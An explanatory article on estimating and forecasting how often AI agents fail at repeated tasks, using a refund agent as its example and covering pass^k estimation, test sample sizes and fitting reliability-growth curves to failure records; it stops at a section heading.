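# Forecasting AI Reliability on Repeated Tasks by Extrapolating Learning Curves

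## What a reliability forecast predicts, and what counts as repetition

A reliability forecast estimates how often an AI system will fail at a given kind of task in the future, based on how often it has failed so far. Such forecasts matter most for routine work that an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) does many times over. For example, a retailer might use an agent to handle 500 refund requests a day. The agent reads the customer's message, finds the order, checks it against the refund policy, asks for any missing information and issues the payment. It gets about one request in fifty wrong, or ten a day. The owner would stop having staff check its work if it failed less than once in a thousand requests, which is about once every two days. A reliability forecast would estimate when the agent will reach that rate, either as a number of further cases or as a date.

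It makes sense to forecast how many cases an agent will need if handling refunds, or something that happens alongside it, makes the agent better. If the improvement comes from elsewhere, such as a developer releasing a better model next spring, it makes sense to forecast a date instead. A curve through past failures can look the same in both situations.

### Reliability, runs and versions

Reliability is the probability that a system does a stated task correctly, under stated conditions, over a stated number of attempts. A run is one complete attempt, here one refund request from the first message to the last action. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, and the failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment. The natural unit for refunds is the run, but other fields use different units. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*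 (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The choice of unit can matter because an agent that starts to take on longer requests may fail more often per run but no more often per hour of work.

A reliability forecast depends on what counts as a correct run. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, from 507 simulated business requests that include refunds and order changes. A run passes only if the records the agent leaves behind meet every check: the right order has changed, the refund exists, and no other customer's record has changed. Many of the failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions, so a retailer that counted only error messages would underestimate the failure rate. In *τ-bench*, an earlier benchmark of retail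 and airline requests, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) also compare the final database with the one right outcome. They acknowledge that an agent can leave the database exactly as it should be and still have skipped the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

A failure rate also counts all failures equally. One failure in a thousand is tolerable if the agent formats a receipt badly, but not if it deletes the order database. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use "reliability" for a wider set of properties, including how well an agent copes with changed conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm it does when it fails.

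A version is one fixed configuration of model, instructions, tools and harness. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its context (the text that the model can see at any moment) and runs its actions. If the retailer swaps the model, rewrites the refund policy in the instructions or changes how the harness retries a failed payment, the result is a new version, even if customers see the same name on the screen. If two versions produced 20 failures in 1,000 runs between them, that total is weak evidence about either one. Li and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, tool definitions and simulated customers so that differences in score would come from the models.

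Repetition also has two meanings. On a benchmark, researchers run the identical task again. Li and colleagues reset the database before each attempt and keep attempts from sharing any records, so one run cannot affect the next. On τ-bench, the customer's brief and the database stay the same, and the only variation is in how the language models on each side of the conversation word their messages. In the retailer's shop, requests never repeat exactly. Customers phrase things differently, orders differ, and suppliers occasionally change a date format. A production record therefore counts runs of one kind of task under slightly different conditions, and its failure rate depends on the mix of requests as well as on the agent.

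### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k runs succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting a certain refund right, independently on each run, then pass@3 is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 and pass^3 is 0.9³ = 0.729.

In practice nobody knows the 90% beforehand. Yao and colleagues estimate both measures from n runs of a task, of which c succeed. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Then:

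- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 2, pass^2 is 28/45 (0.62) and pass@2 is 1 − 1/45 (0.98). The benchmark score for each metric is its average over all tasks.

Pass@k suits work in which a quick test can pick out a good attempt, as when a programmer runs unit tests on several drafts of the same code. A refund agent can't retry in this way, because the first wrong payment has already left the account. Pass^k is a better measure for that kind of work, and it can be far lower than pass@k. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 10.93% in all 20 runs, with a single-run success rate of 51.70%.

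An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. In their results, Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-run score, 66.50%. If every task had given it that same chance of success, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It actually did so on 47.53%, and it averaged about 36% on the rest. A retailer with a 2% failure rate may likewise find that most kinds of refund almost never fail while one kind fails repeatedly.

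The owner's target is an error rate of one in a thousand, which does not guarantee 1,000 correct refunds in a row. At that error rate, the chance that all 1,000 refunds in two days' work are correct is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%.

### Where learning curves come from

A learning curve relates performance to accumulated experience. In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who was his own only subject, reported how many times he had to read lists of nonsense syllables before he could recite them without a mistake. When he relearned the same lists on successive days, he needed fewer readings each day. He also plotted readings against list length, and found that 12 syllables took him about 17 readings and 24 took 44. This plot rises steeply and then flattens, as a plot of growing skill might, but its horizontal axis shows the size of the task rather than the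 amount of practice.

The American engineer Theodore Paul Wright brought the idea into industry in 1936 with a study of aircraft costs. The labour per aircraft fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function*, a study of how reliable such curves are, calls this pattern both the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" and the "Minus One-third Curve". The names are equivalent because 2 to the power −1/3 is about 0.79, so each doubling cuts the labour per aircraft to about four fifths of its previous level. Psychologists found a similar pattern in human skill and named it the power law of practice. Under this law, the logarithm of the time a person needs for a task falls in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of practice trials.

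Wright's law concerns cost and the law of practice concerns speed. Neither covers the probability of a wrong result, so anyone who fits a curve of the same shape to an AI agent's failures has to check that the failures follow it.

Later research found that the power law of practice was due in large part to averaging. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported in 2000 that individual people more closely follow an exponential curve, in which the remaining room for improvement shrinks by the same fraction with every trial. Averaging many such curves can produce a power law that no individual follows. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) gave a mathematical proof of this for several distributions of learning rates. If the learning rates λ follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the average of the individual curves e^(−λt) is (1 + t/b)^(−a), a power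 function of practice t. This happens because fast learners soon have little left to gain, and from then on the average improves at the pace of the slow learners. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) re-examined individual data and found support for a delayed exponential, in which improvement is slow to start, in a clear majority of the experimental set-ups.

Pooled refunds can behave in the same way. Two equally common kinds of request might both fail 10% of the time at first, with engineers' repairs halving the failure rate of one kind every 1,000 runs and of the other every 4,000. After 4,000 runs the pooled rate is 2.8%. An analyst who expects the same proportional drop over the next 4,000 runs will forecast 0.8%, but the true figure will be 1.3%, because almost all the remaining failures belong to the slow kind. The pooled rate takes longer and longer to halve even though each kind's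 halving time is constant, and the shape of the pooled curve will change if the mix of requests changes.

### Four horizontal axes

The plots that people use to forecast the reliability of AI agents have at least four different quantities along the bottom.

Repetition can mean the number of runs by a single unchanged system. If the version stays fixed and nothing carries over between runs, the learning curve should be flat. More runs make the estimate of the failure rate more precise, but they do not lower the rate. If an agent failed on 20 of its last 1,000 refunds, it should fail on about 20 of the next 1,000, provided that the requests stay similar. That forecast is useful for staffing a complaints desk. An owner who wants a lower failure rate won't get it from further cases unless the agent has some means of learning from use. A running average of the failure rate can mislead here, because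 it jumps about at first and then settles, which may look like learning on a chart.

While engineers are fixing faults, each run in the exposure count is a chance to discover what is wrong, and the improvement comes from the repairs that follow. A reliability-growth model describes statistically how the failure rate falls during this process. It can predict the failure rate after another 10,000 refunds, provided the engineers keep finding and fixing faults as they have so far. Rare faults slow this work. At the retailer's volume, a fault that occurs once in 5,000 runs appears about every ten days, and someone has to notice it, find the cause and repair it without breaking anything else. Of the four plots, this one is closest to Wright's aircraft factory, where people also changed the process as the count rose. It is the only one on which "after how many more cases" can have a finite answer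 for an agent that does not learn by itself.

Each point is a different model when the horizontal axis shows release dates. Rabanser and colleagues plot models released over 24 months this way, and trends in time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, are similar. Such a trend can suggest what a typical new model will be able to do by a given date if developers keep up their pace. It does not use the retailer's own count of refunds, and it does not determine how new models will perform on one particular job. In the tests by Li and colleagues, three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.36%, 61.91% and 58.31% on single runs, so the newest did worst. Instructions tuned to the newer models might have changed that order, but a retailer who only swapped one model for the next in that setting would have seen more failures.

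The last quantity is the number of steps within one long task. The curve shows the chance that a run has not failed after a given number of steps, and it can only go down. Its slope depends on the hazard, the rate of failing at a given point in a task if the run has not failed earlier. With a constant hazard of 1% per step, a five-step refund succeeds 95% of the time and a twenty-step refund 82% of the time. The curve helps predict how often the agent will succeed if the retailer gives it longer tasks, but not how reliable it will be next month, because the curve describes the task, like Ebbinghaus's list lengths. Even for predicting success on longer tasks, step counts are not enough. Li and colleagues' retail tasks need 4.4 actions on average and their car-insurance tasks 4.7, yet 14 models had an average success rate of 58.81% on the retail tasks and 33.18% on the insurance tasks.

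A chart of the retailer's failures by calendar week combines the effects of different kinds of change. If failures halve in one week, the engineers may have repaired a fault, the supplier may have replaced the model, or a sale may have brought in many simple two-step returns. The owner can separate these causes only if the log records the version, request type and number of steps for each run.

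## Estimating reliability from repeated runs of the same task

A retailer can estimate how reliable its refund agent is by running the same version several times on each of a set of past requests with known right answers. Ten runs on each of 100 requests give 1,000 results. The overall success rate is easy to calculate, but it takes more work to find out whether the failures are spread across all the requests or concentrated in a few, and to decide how much to trust the counts.

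### From counts to probabilities

If an agent succeeds at a task in c of n runs, c/n is an unbiased estimate of its success rate, meaning that it would average out to the true rate if the retailer repeated the whole test many times. Raising c/n to the power k, however, gives an estimate of pass^k that is too high on average. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25%. In two runs, it succeeds twice with probability 1/4, once with probability 1/2 and never with probability 1/4. The squared success fractions are 1, 0.25 and 0, and their average, weighted by these probabilities, is 37.5%.

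The pass^k estimator, C(c, k) / C(n, k), corrects this. It is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is p, any given group of k runs has probability p^k of being all successes, so the share averages p^k. In the two-run example, the estimator gives 1, 0 and 0, which average to the correct 25% when weighted by their probabilities.

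This method requires n to be at least k, so ten runs per task cannot give pass^20. When k equals n, the estimate for a single task is 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise, so it is informative only when averaged over many tasks. With 95% confidence, eight successes in eight runs on one task show only that its success rate is above 69%, and 20 in 20 show only that it is above 86%. Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half of Li and colleagues' business tasks in all 20 runs, but it may well fail some of those tasks one time in twenty, since a task with that failure rate has a 36% chance of 20 successes in 20 runs.

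### Differences between tasks

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs. If every task has the same 80% chance of success, pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, pass^4 is 80%. In the second case, the agent's owner could have staff handle the tasks it always fails and leave the rest to the agent. This wouldn't work in the first case, because the agent might fail on any task.

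For two runs, pass^2 equals the variance of the success rates between tasks plus the square of the average success rate. For any k, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) shows that pass^k is at least the average success rate to the power k when runs share a hidden condition, such as task difficulty. It recommends treating a large gap between pass^k and that power as a warning that the runs are not interchangeable.

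The gap is large in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in real software. They tested three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran every task ten times in each combination. The table compares the results for two of these agents with what would happen if all 500 tasks were equally hard.

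| | Devstral-2 | DeepSWE-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 63.5% | 34.4% |
| All five runs succeed, measured | 49.1% | 15.5% |
| All five succeed, if tasks were equally hard | 10.3% | 0.5% |
| At least one of five succeeds, measured | 76.2% | 52.9% |
| At least one succeeds, if tasks were equally hard | 99.4% | 87.9% |

An analyst who knew only the single-run rates would have been far too pessimistic about repeated success and far too optimistic about retries.

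Agents with similar averages can also differ in how consistently they solve the same task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, and counts a run as a success only if it gets full credit at every step. Over four runs per task, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of runs and solved 24.6% of tasks at least once. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of runs but solved more of the tasks at least once, 27.5%. Fable therefore succeeded in about 72% of its runs on the tasks it solved at least once, and Argon in about 37% of its runs on the tasks it solved at least once.

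Two settings with similar pass^2 can still differ widely over more runs. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks, reports eight runs per task for a Claude Opus model in two settings. Pass^2 was 32.7% in the first setting and 29.6% in the second. But the model passed six tasks in all eight runs in the first setting and only two in the second, so pass^8 was 24% in the first and 8% in the second. The model passed 17 tasks at least once in the first setting and 18 in the second. *SEATauBench* (2026) summarizes repeated runs in one number by dividing pass^3 by the single-run success rate. The ratio is 1 if the agent either always or never solves each task. But it also rises with the success rate, so it is a poor way to compare a strong agent with a weak one.

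Differences between tasks also limit how much further runs can improve a reliability estimate. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 on the same 500 tasks ten times, its score had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across runs. More runs would give a very precise estimate of its average on those tasks, but a different set of 500 similar tasks would give a different average. On these figures, that source of error has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, however often the agent repeats the original tasks. A retailer with a budget for 1,000 runs will therefore usually get a better estimate of its agent's overall failure rate from 1,000 different requests than from 100 requests repeated ten times. Repeating requests is useful when the retailer wants to know which ones the agent handles unreliably.

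### How many runs high reliability takes

If an agent fails at a rate q, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below q, the owner needs enough runs without a failure to bring that chance down to 5% or less. This takes 299 runs for 99% reliability and 2,995 for 99.9%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives the figure of 299 for harmful outputs. The "rule of three" is the approximation that n runs without a failure put the failure rate below 3/n.

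Each failure during the test raises the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) works this out for control programs trained by trial and error, here one that steers a simulated robot. To show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The same method gives these figures for the higher standards at 95% confidence:

| Failures in the test | Runs needed for 99% | Runs needed for 99.9% |
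|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

The retailer handles 500 requests a day, so it would see 2,995 in six days. Checking every one for errors that the agent did not report would take more work. Rarer failures would take too long to test for this way. If the owner could tolerate a deleted order database only once in a million requests, it would take about three million runs without a deletion, or 16 years of business, to show that the agent meets that standard.

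A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 2,000 requests has half the failure rate the retailer is willing to accept, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. It would have a 46% chance of passing the longer test that allows three failures. Almost any agent can pass a short test. Kaur calculates that a clean record over 520 runs is 0.77 times as likely from a system that fails once in 1,000 runs as from one that fails once in 2,000, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand would hardly change their mind.

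*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that a business run each test case three to five times before releasing a new version, and count a case as passed only if every run succeeds. This rule usually catches a case that fails half the time, but a case that fails one time in ten still passes three runs 73% of the time.

### Ten runs on a network-attack range

Long tasks cost much more per run, so testers usually have only a handful of results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and that no earlier model had completed it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber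 capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved state) of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

The success rate appears to double between 3 successes in 10 runs and 6 in 10, but the exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) intervals overlap, at about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. The ends of each interval are the true rates at which a result at least that high or at least that low would be implausible. For 3 in 10, a true rate of 7% would produce three or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and a true rate of 65% would produce three or fewer equally rarely.

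Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so comparing the counts directly is better. If both checkpoints had the same success rate and finished nine runs between them, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur 37% of the time, so the runs alone do not establish an improvement. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% would require roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each run.

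The newer checkpoint is probably better, based on evidence outside those 20 runs. It finished AISI's other range in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had finished that range before. This is weak evidence on its own too, since a three-to-zero split between equally good systems would happen 21% of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the later version much stronger than the early one. Those benchmarks include AISI's ranges, so the two findings overlap somewhat. The success rate on the 32-step range remains uncertain and could be anywhere from about one in four to nearly nine in ten.

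AISI got more information from each run by also counting the steps that a model completed. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, so counting only completed attacks would have given it the same score as a model that completed no steps.

A retailer with many short tasks can compare both versions more precisely by running them on the same requests. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) labels each task by whether the agent solves it in every run, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose label changed. If 12 requests became reliable under the new version and 4 stopped being reliable, the test gives the chance that 16 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly. That chance is about 8%, so the retailer should hesitate to call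 the new version better. For average scores, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine passes through their 500 tasks for each agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes 36.

### When runs are not independent

These calculations assume that the result of one run of a task does not affect another run's chance of success. The simplest way to violate this assumption is to let changes from one run carry over to the next. If the first run refunds an order in the real database, the order is already refunded when the second run starts, so the task is different. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore limits the estimators for pass@k and pass^k to runs that leave everything outside the agent unchanged for the next run.

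Shared infrastructure causes a subtler problem. If the retailer launches 50 test runs together and the payment service slows down, many of them may fail for the same reason. Even weak correlation between runs can make the estimate much less precise. If results within each batch of ten have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 runs measure the average failure rate only about as precisely as 526 independent runs would.

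Ten failures in a row could come from a bad hour on the server or from a hard request, and the results alone may not show which. Running the same request on different days helps to separate the two. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used public data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, all the runs had the same outcome, against about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao grouped runs by start time and checked whether two runs from the same batch succeeded together more often than two from different batches. The estimated extra correlation was close to zero in both of METR's data releases. But in simulations the test detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time, so it could easily have missed a problem of that size.

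Repeated runs are also less informative when the output is nearly deterministic. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the agent produced exactly the same output every time, 299 runs of one request would provide no more information than one run. Li and colleagues found something close to this with Claude Opus 4.6 on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. They flagged its outputs as unusually repetitive, and its score for succeeding in all five runs, 93.90%, was almost the same as its single-run score, 94.15%.

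Setting the temperature to zero does not usually make an agent fully repeatable. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order can change with the other requests the server is processing. Bjarnason and colleagues found as much variation between passes at temperature zero as at the usual settings. In one example at temperature zero, two runs of a model produced the same first 93 tokens and then worded the next thought differently. One run then searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and fixed the fault. Temperature can also change the success rate. With the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended setting and 20.4% at zero, so a retailer should test its agent at the temperature it will use with customers.

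Rerunning a test because of its result inflates the reliability estimate, and this mistake is easy to make and hard to detect afterwards. Suppose a tester assumes that every failure was a server fault, reruns it once, and keeps the second result. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will then score 96%. Repeating the whole test until it shows no failures has a similar effect. An agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, but if the tester tries five times, the chance of at least one clean record rises to 23%. Testers can avoid this by deciding in advance how many runs to do and which technical faults make a run invalid, and by keeping a record of every run.

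### Test tasks and real requests

Independent runs on a fixed set of tasks still measure reliability only on tasks like those. If an agent passed all 25 Bank-World tasks in all eight runs, the tester would have 200 successes but only 25 different tasks. If those tasks are treated as a random sample of banking work, passing all 25 is compatible with the agent failing on 11% of banking tasks.

Benchmarks are rarely random samples of anyone's work. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.24% on single runs of HumanEval+, but only about two thirds on the business tasks of Li and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its two predecessors on the business tasks but ranked first among OpenAI's models on the programming problems. Test conditions can also be easier than real ones. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would set off security alerts, so AISI could not say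 whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

Errors in the answer key matter more as agents improve. If the key is wrong for one task in 100, a perfect agent will appear to be 99% reliable, however many times it runs each task. When Yao and colleagues built the retail part of τ-bench, they ran each task more than 40 times with one model and checked every task with a low success rate for design mistakes. Other researchers have since made further corrections to the retail and airline tasks. Inspecting failures does not catch errors that let a wrong result pass.

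The retailer can avoid some of these problems by testing on a sample of its own recent requests, but the mix will still change. Suppose the agent fails on 0.5% of simple returns and 8% of refunds split between a card and store credit. If the test set is half and half, the measured failure rate is 4.25%. If only a tenth of real requests are split refunds, the true rate is 1.25%, and it will rise if the retailer starts promoting store credit. If the retailer measures a separate failure rate for each type of request, it can reweight them to get the new overall rate whenever the mix changes.

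Each type then needs its own sample. If split refunds with a foreign card make up 1% of requests, the retailer sees five a day and would need two months to collect the 299 failure-free runs required to show 99% reliability on them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat such evidence as applying to a single version, so if the supplier updates the model during those two months, the retailer may have to discard the earlier runs.

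## Fitting a curve to a record of failures

Repeated runs of one version of the agent show how often it fails now. To forecast how often the agent will fail later, the retailer needs a failure record from a period when its engineers were finding and repairing faults. Each repair creates a new version, but a reliability-growth model fits one falling curve to the failure rate across a long series of small repairs. This is reasonable only while no single change, such as a new AI model, outweighs the rest.

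### What to record

The definition of failure has to stay the same throughout the record. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that failures with different consequences may need separate categories. The retailer might fit one curve to wrong payments and another to badly worded messages. Its engineers will probably work harder to prevent wrong payments, so the rate of wrong payments should fall faster.

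Staff also have to keep checking for failures just as carefully. If they catch 90% of the agent's mistakes in the first week but only 50% once they trust it, the recorded failure rate will fall by 44% even if the agent has not improved.

Each failure then needs a position on the exposure axis. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest that cycles of use or calls to the algorithm often suit AI systems better than calendar time. During a sale, the retailer's failures might rise from 84 to 126 a week while requests double from 3,500 to 7,000, so the failure rate would fall from 2.4% to 1.8% even as the weekly count rose. Pan and colleagues point out that no rate can be estimated from incident reports without a measure of exposure.

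Rabanser and colleagues consider failure, range of use and operating conditions currently ill-defined for language-model agents. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and its environment keeps changing. A refund desk is an easier case than most because the owner can list the kinds of request and check whether their proportions have changed.

### The main forms

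Write N(t) for the expected number of failures by run t, and u(t) for the failure rate at run t, which is the slope of N(t). These are the forms that analysts use most often:

| Form | Expected failures N(t) | Failure rate u(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (Duane, Crow-AMSAA) | λt^β | λβt^(β−1) |
| Exponential decline (Goel-Okumoto) | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | abe^(−bt) |
| Exponential approach to a floor c | ct + a(1 − e^(−bt)) | c + abe^(−bt) |
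| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ) ln(1 + θu₀t) | u₀ / (1 + θu₀t) |
| Gompertz | a(g^(h^t) − g), with g and h between 0 and 1 | a ln(g) ln(h) h^t g^(h^t) |

The power law comes from tests of aircraft accessories. *Reliability Growth* (2015), the National Research Council's review of how the US Department of Defense uses these models, traces it to Duane. He reported in 1964 that total failures plotted against total test time on logarithmic scales formed a roughly straight line. Crow later gave the pattern a statistical basis, and the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularized it. The failure rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1 and rises if β is above 1. The current failure rate is β times the running average N(t)/t, so quoting the running average makes an improving agent look worse than it is.

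The Goel-Okumoto form assumes a fixed number of equally common faults, so each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which counts more than a hundred reliability-growth models, describes a finite number of defects as a typical assumption. This assumption is doubtful for software that developers change every week, since each change can add faults. The Musa-Okumoto form assumes instead that each failure leads to a repair that lowers the rate by the same proportion. Each repair therefore brings a smaller gain than the last, and the total number of failures has no limit. The Gompertz form allows the failure rate to rise before it falls, as it might if testers need time to find the agent's weak points.

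Besides repair, the Goel-Okumoto formula can describe the chance that a single run has succeeded by a given step. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives it for the case where failures are rare, with t counting steps within the run.

Novikov (2026) argues in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that whether a learning curve is exponential or a power law depends mainly on the work and less on the learner. In the simplest version of his model, a learner masters each situation the first time it occurs, so the error rate is the chance that the next situation is new. This rate falls exponentially if all situations are equally common, and as a power law if a few are common and very many are rare.

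Faults that engineers repair after their first appearance would behave the same way. Suppose the k-th most common fault has probability proportional to k^(−(1+α)). By run t, the engineers have seen most of the faults that occur more than once every t runs, and the number of these grows as t^(1/(1+α)). The combined probability of the remaining faults then follows a power law, proportional to t^(−α/(1+α)). But Novikov stresses that several mechanisms produce curves of this shape, so a good fit to a power law does not establish that the faults follow this pattern.

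### From a form to an estimate

Failures depend partly on chance, so a forecast also needs a model of the scatter around the curve. The usual choice is a non-homogeneous Poisson process. In this model, the failure counts in separate stretches of runs are independent, and each count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The process is called "non-homogeneous" because the failure rate can change over time.

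To estimate the parameters, an analyst looks for the curve that gives the observed log the highest probability. A run that fails contributes its failure rate u to this probability, and a run that succeeds contributes 1 − u, which is close to e^(−u) when u is small. Multiplying over all T runs gives the likelihood:

L = u(t₁) × u(t₂) × … × u(t_r) × e^(−N(T))

Here t₁ to t_r are the run numbers of the r failures. Raising the curve where failures occurred increases L, but raising it anywhere increases N(T), which reduces L. The best curve is therefore high where failures are frequent and low where they are rare.

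For the power law, this gives simple formulas:

- β = r / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)
- λ = r / T^β

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends using r − 1 instead of r in the formula for β, to remove a bias that matters in short records. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* works through a 1,500-hour test with ten failures, at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours. The logarithms add up to 18.6, so β is 9/18.6, or 0.48. The estimated mean time between failures at the end of the test is 310 hours, with an 80% confidence interval of 158 to 549 hours. These ten failures are enough to establish an improvement, but they leave the current failure rate uncertain by a factor of more than three.

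### A worked example

Suppose the retailer's agent has 100 failures by run 1,000 and 400 by run 10,000, which is 20 days of business. A power law through these two totals gives:

- β = ln(400/100) / ln(10,000/1,000) = 0.60
- λ = 100 / 1,000^0.602 = 1.56
- u(1,000) = 0.602 × 100/1,000 = 6.0%
- u(10,000) = 0.602 × 400/10,000 = 2.4%

The owner wants a failure rate of 0.1%, so the rate has to fall by another factor of 24. Under this power law, the rate falls in proportion to t^(−0.398), so total exposure has to grow about 3,000-fold. The agent would reach the target after about 30 million runs, which would take roughly 160 years at 500 requests a day.

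An exponential decline through the same two failure rates gives a very different forecast. The rate falls from 6.0% to 2.4% over 9,000 runs, so b is ln(2.5)/9,000, or 0.000102 per run. To fall by a further factor of 24, the rate needs ln(24)/0.000102, or about 31,000, more runs, so the agent reaches 0.1% at about run 41,000. The retailer would reach that rate in two months. This curve would suit an agent that began with about 650 equally common faults, if each caused a failure about once in 9,800 runs and disappeared permanently after the first one.

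Each forecast also needs an interval. If the full log gives the same β, NIST's formula puts the current failure rate between 2.1% and 2.8% with 95% confidence, which is precise enough for most purposes. The projection is much less precise. The standard error of β is about β/√r, or 0.03, so β lies between about 0.54 and 0.66. The agent reaches a 0.1% failure rate at about 8 million runs with the lower value and about 160 million with the upper. This interval still excludes the exponential forecast of 41,000 runs, because it assumes that the power law is the right form.

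### Why several forms fit the same record

An exponential through the two failure rates does not reproduce the two totals exactly. It implies 355 failures between runs 1,000 and 10,000, and the agent had 300. The table below fits four curves to the totals themselves:

| Curve through 100 and 400 failures | Failures by run 5,000 | Failure rate at run 10,000 | Run at which the rate reaches 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
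| Power law | 264 | 2.4% | 30 million |
| Musa-Okumoto | 288 | 1.7% | 196,000 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 316 | 0.8% | 18,000 |
| Power law plus a 0.2% floor | 263 | 2.4% | never |

The middle of the record can rule out some of these curves. If the power law is true, the count at run 5,000 should fall within about 9 of 264 two times out of three. A count of 264 would be strong evidence against the Goel-Okumoto curve and fairly strong evidence against Musa-Okumoto. The retailer could also compare the number of recent failures with the number each curve predicts, since a rate of 2.4% produces 24 failures in 1,000 runs and a rate of 0.8% produces only eight.

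But this agent has failed 400 times. If it had failed a tenth as often, with 10 failures by run 1,000 and 40 by run 10,000, the power law would predict 26 failures by run 5,000, Musa-Okumoto 29 and Goel-Okumoto 32. Chance alone moves the count by about 3, so the record would hardly distinguish the three curves. Reliable agents produce few failures, so the owners who most need a long forecast tend to have the least evidence for choosing a curve.

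Larger records can also fail to distinguish between forms. Analysts often compare forms by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that combines closeness of fit with a penalty for each parameter. Lower scores are better. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) fitted three forms to one company's 224 driving failures and reported scores of 2,769.7, 2,769.8 and 2,770.6, a negligible difference.

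They also propose a check that does not depend on choosing the right form for the curve. The analyst fits a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and draws a confidence band around it. A simpler curve is compatible with the data if it stays inside the band. In their simulations, a Gompertz curve usually passed this check in small samples when it was close to the true curve. When the true curve had bends that the Gompertz curve could not follow, its error barely shrank as they added data. A spline avoids that problem within the record, but it has no fixed shape to extend beyond the last run.

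The power law has known faults even when it fits well. In the retailer's example, it implies 1.56 failures in the first run, which is impossible. The National Research Council notes more generally that the formula does not match physical reality near the start of a test, and that it shows reliability growing continuously even while nobody is changing the system. The failure rate actually falls in steps as engineers install repairs, and the steps are usually larger at first because common faults appear early. If the retailer installs repairs every Friday, the failure rate should be flat from Monday to Thursday, so a smooth curve is at best an average over several weeks.

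### Floors

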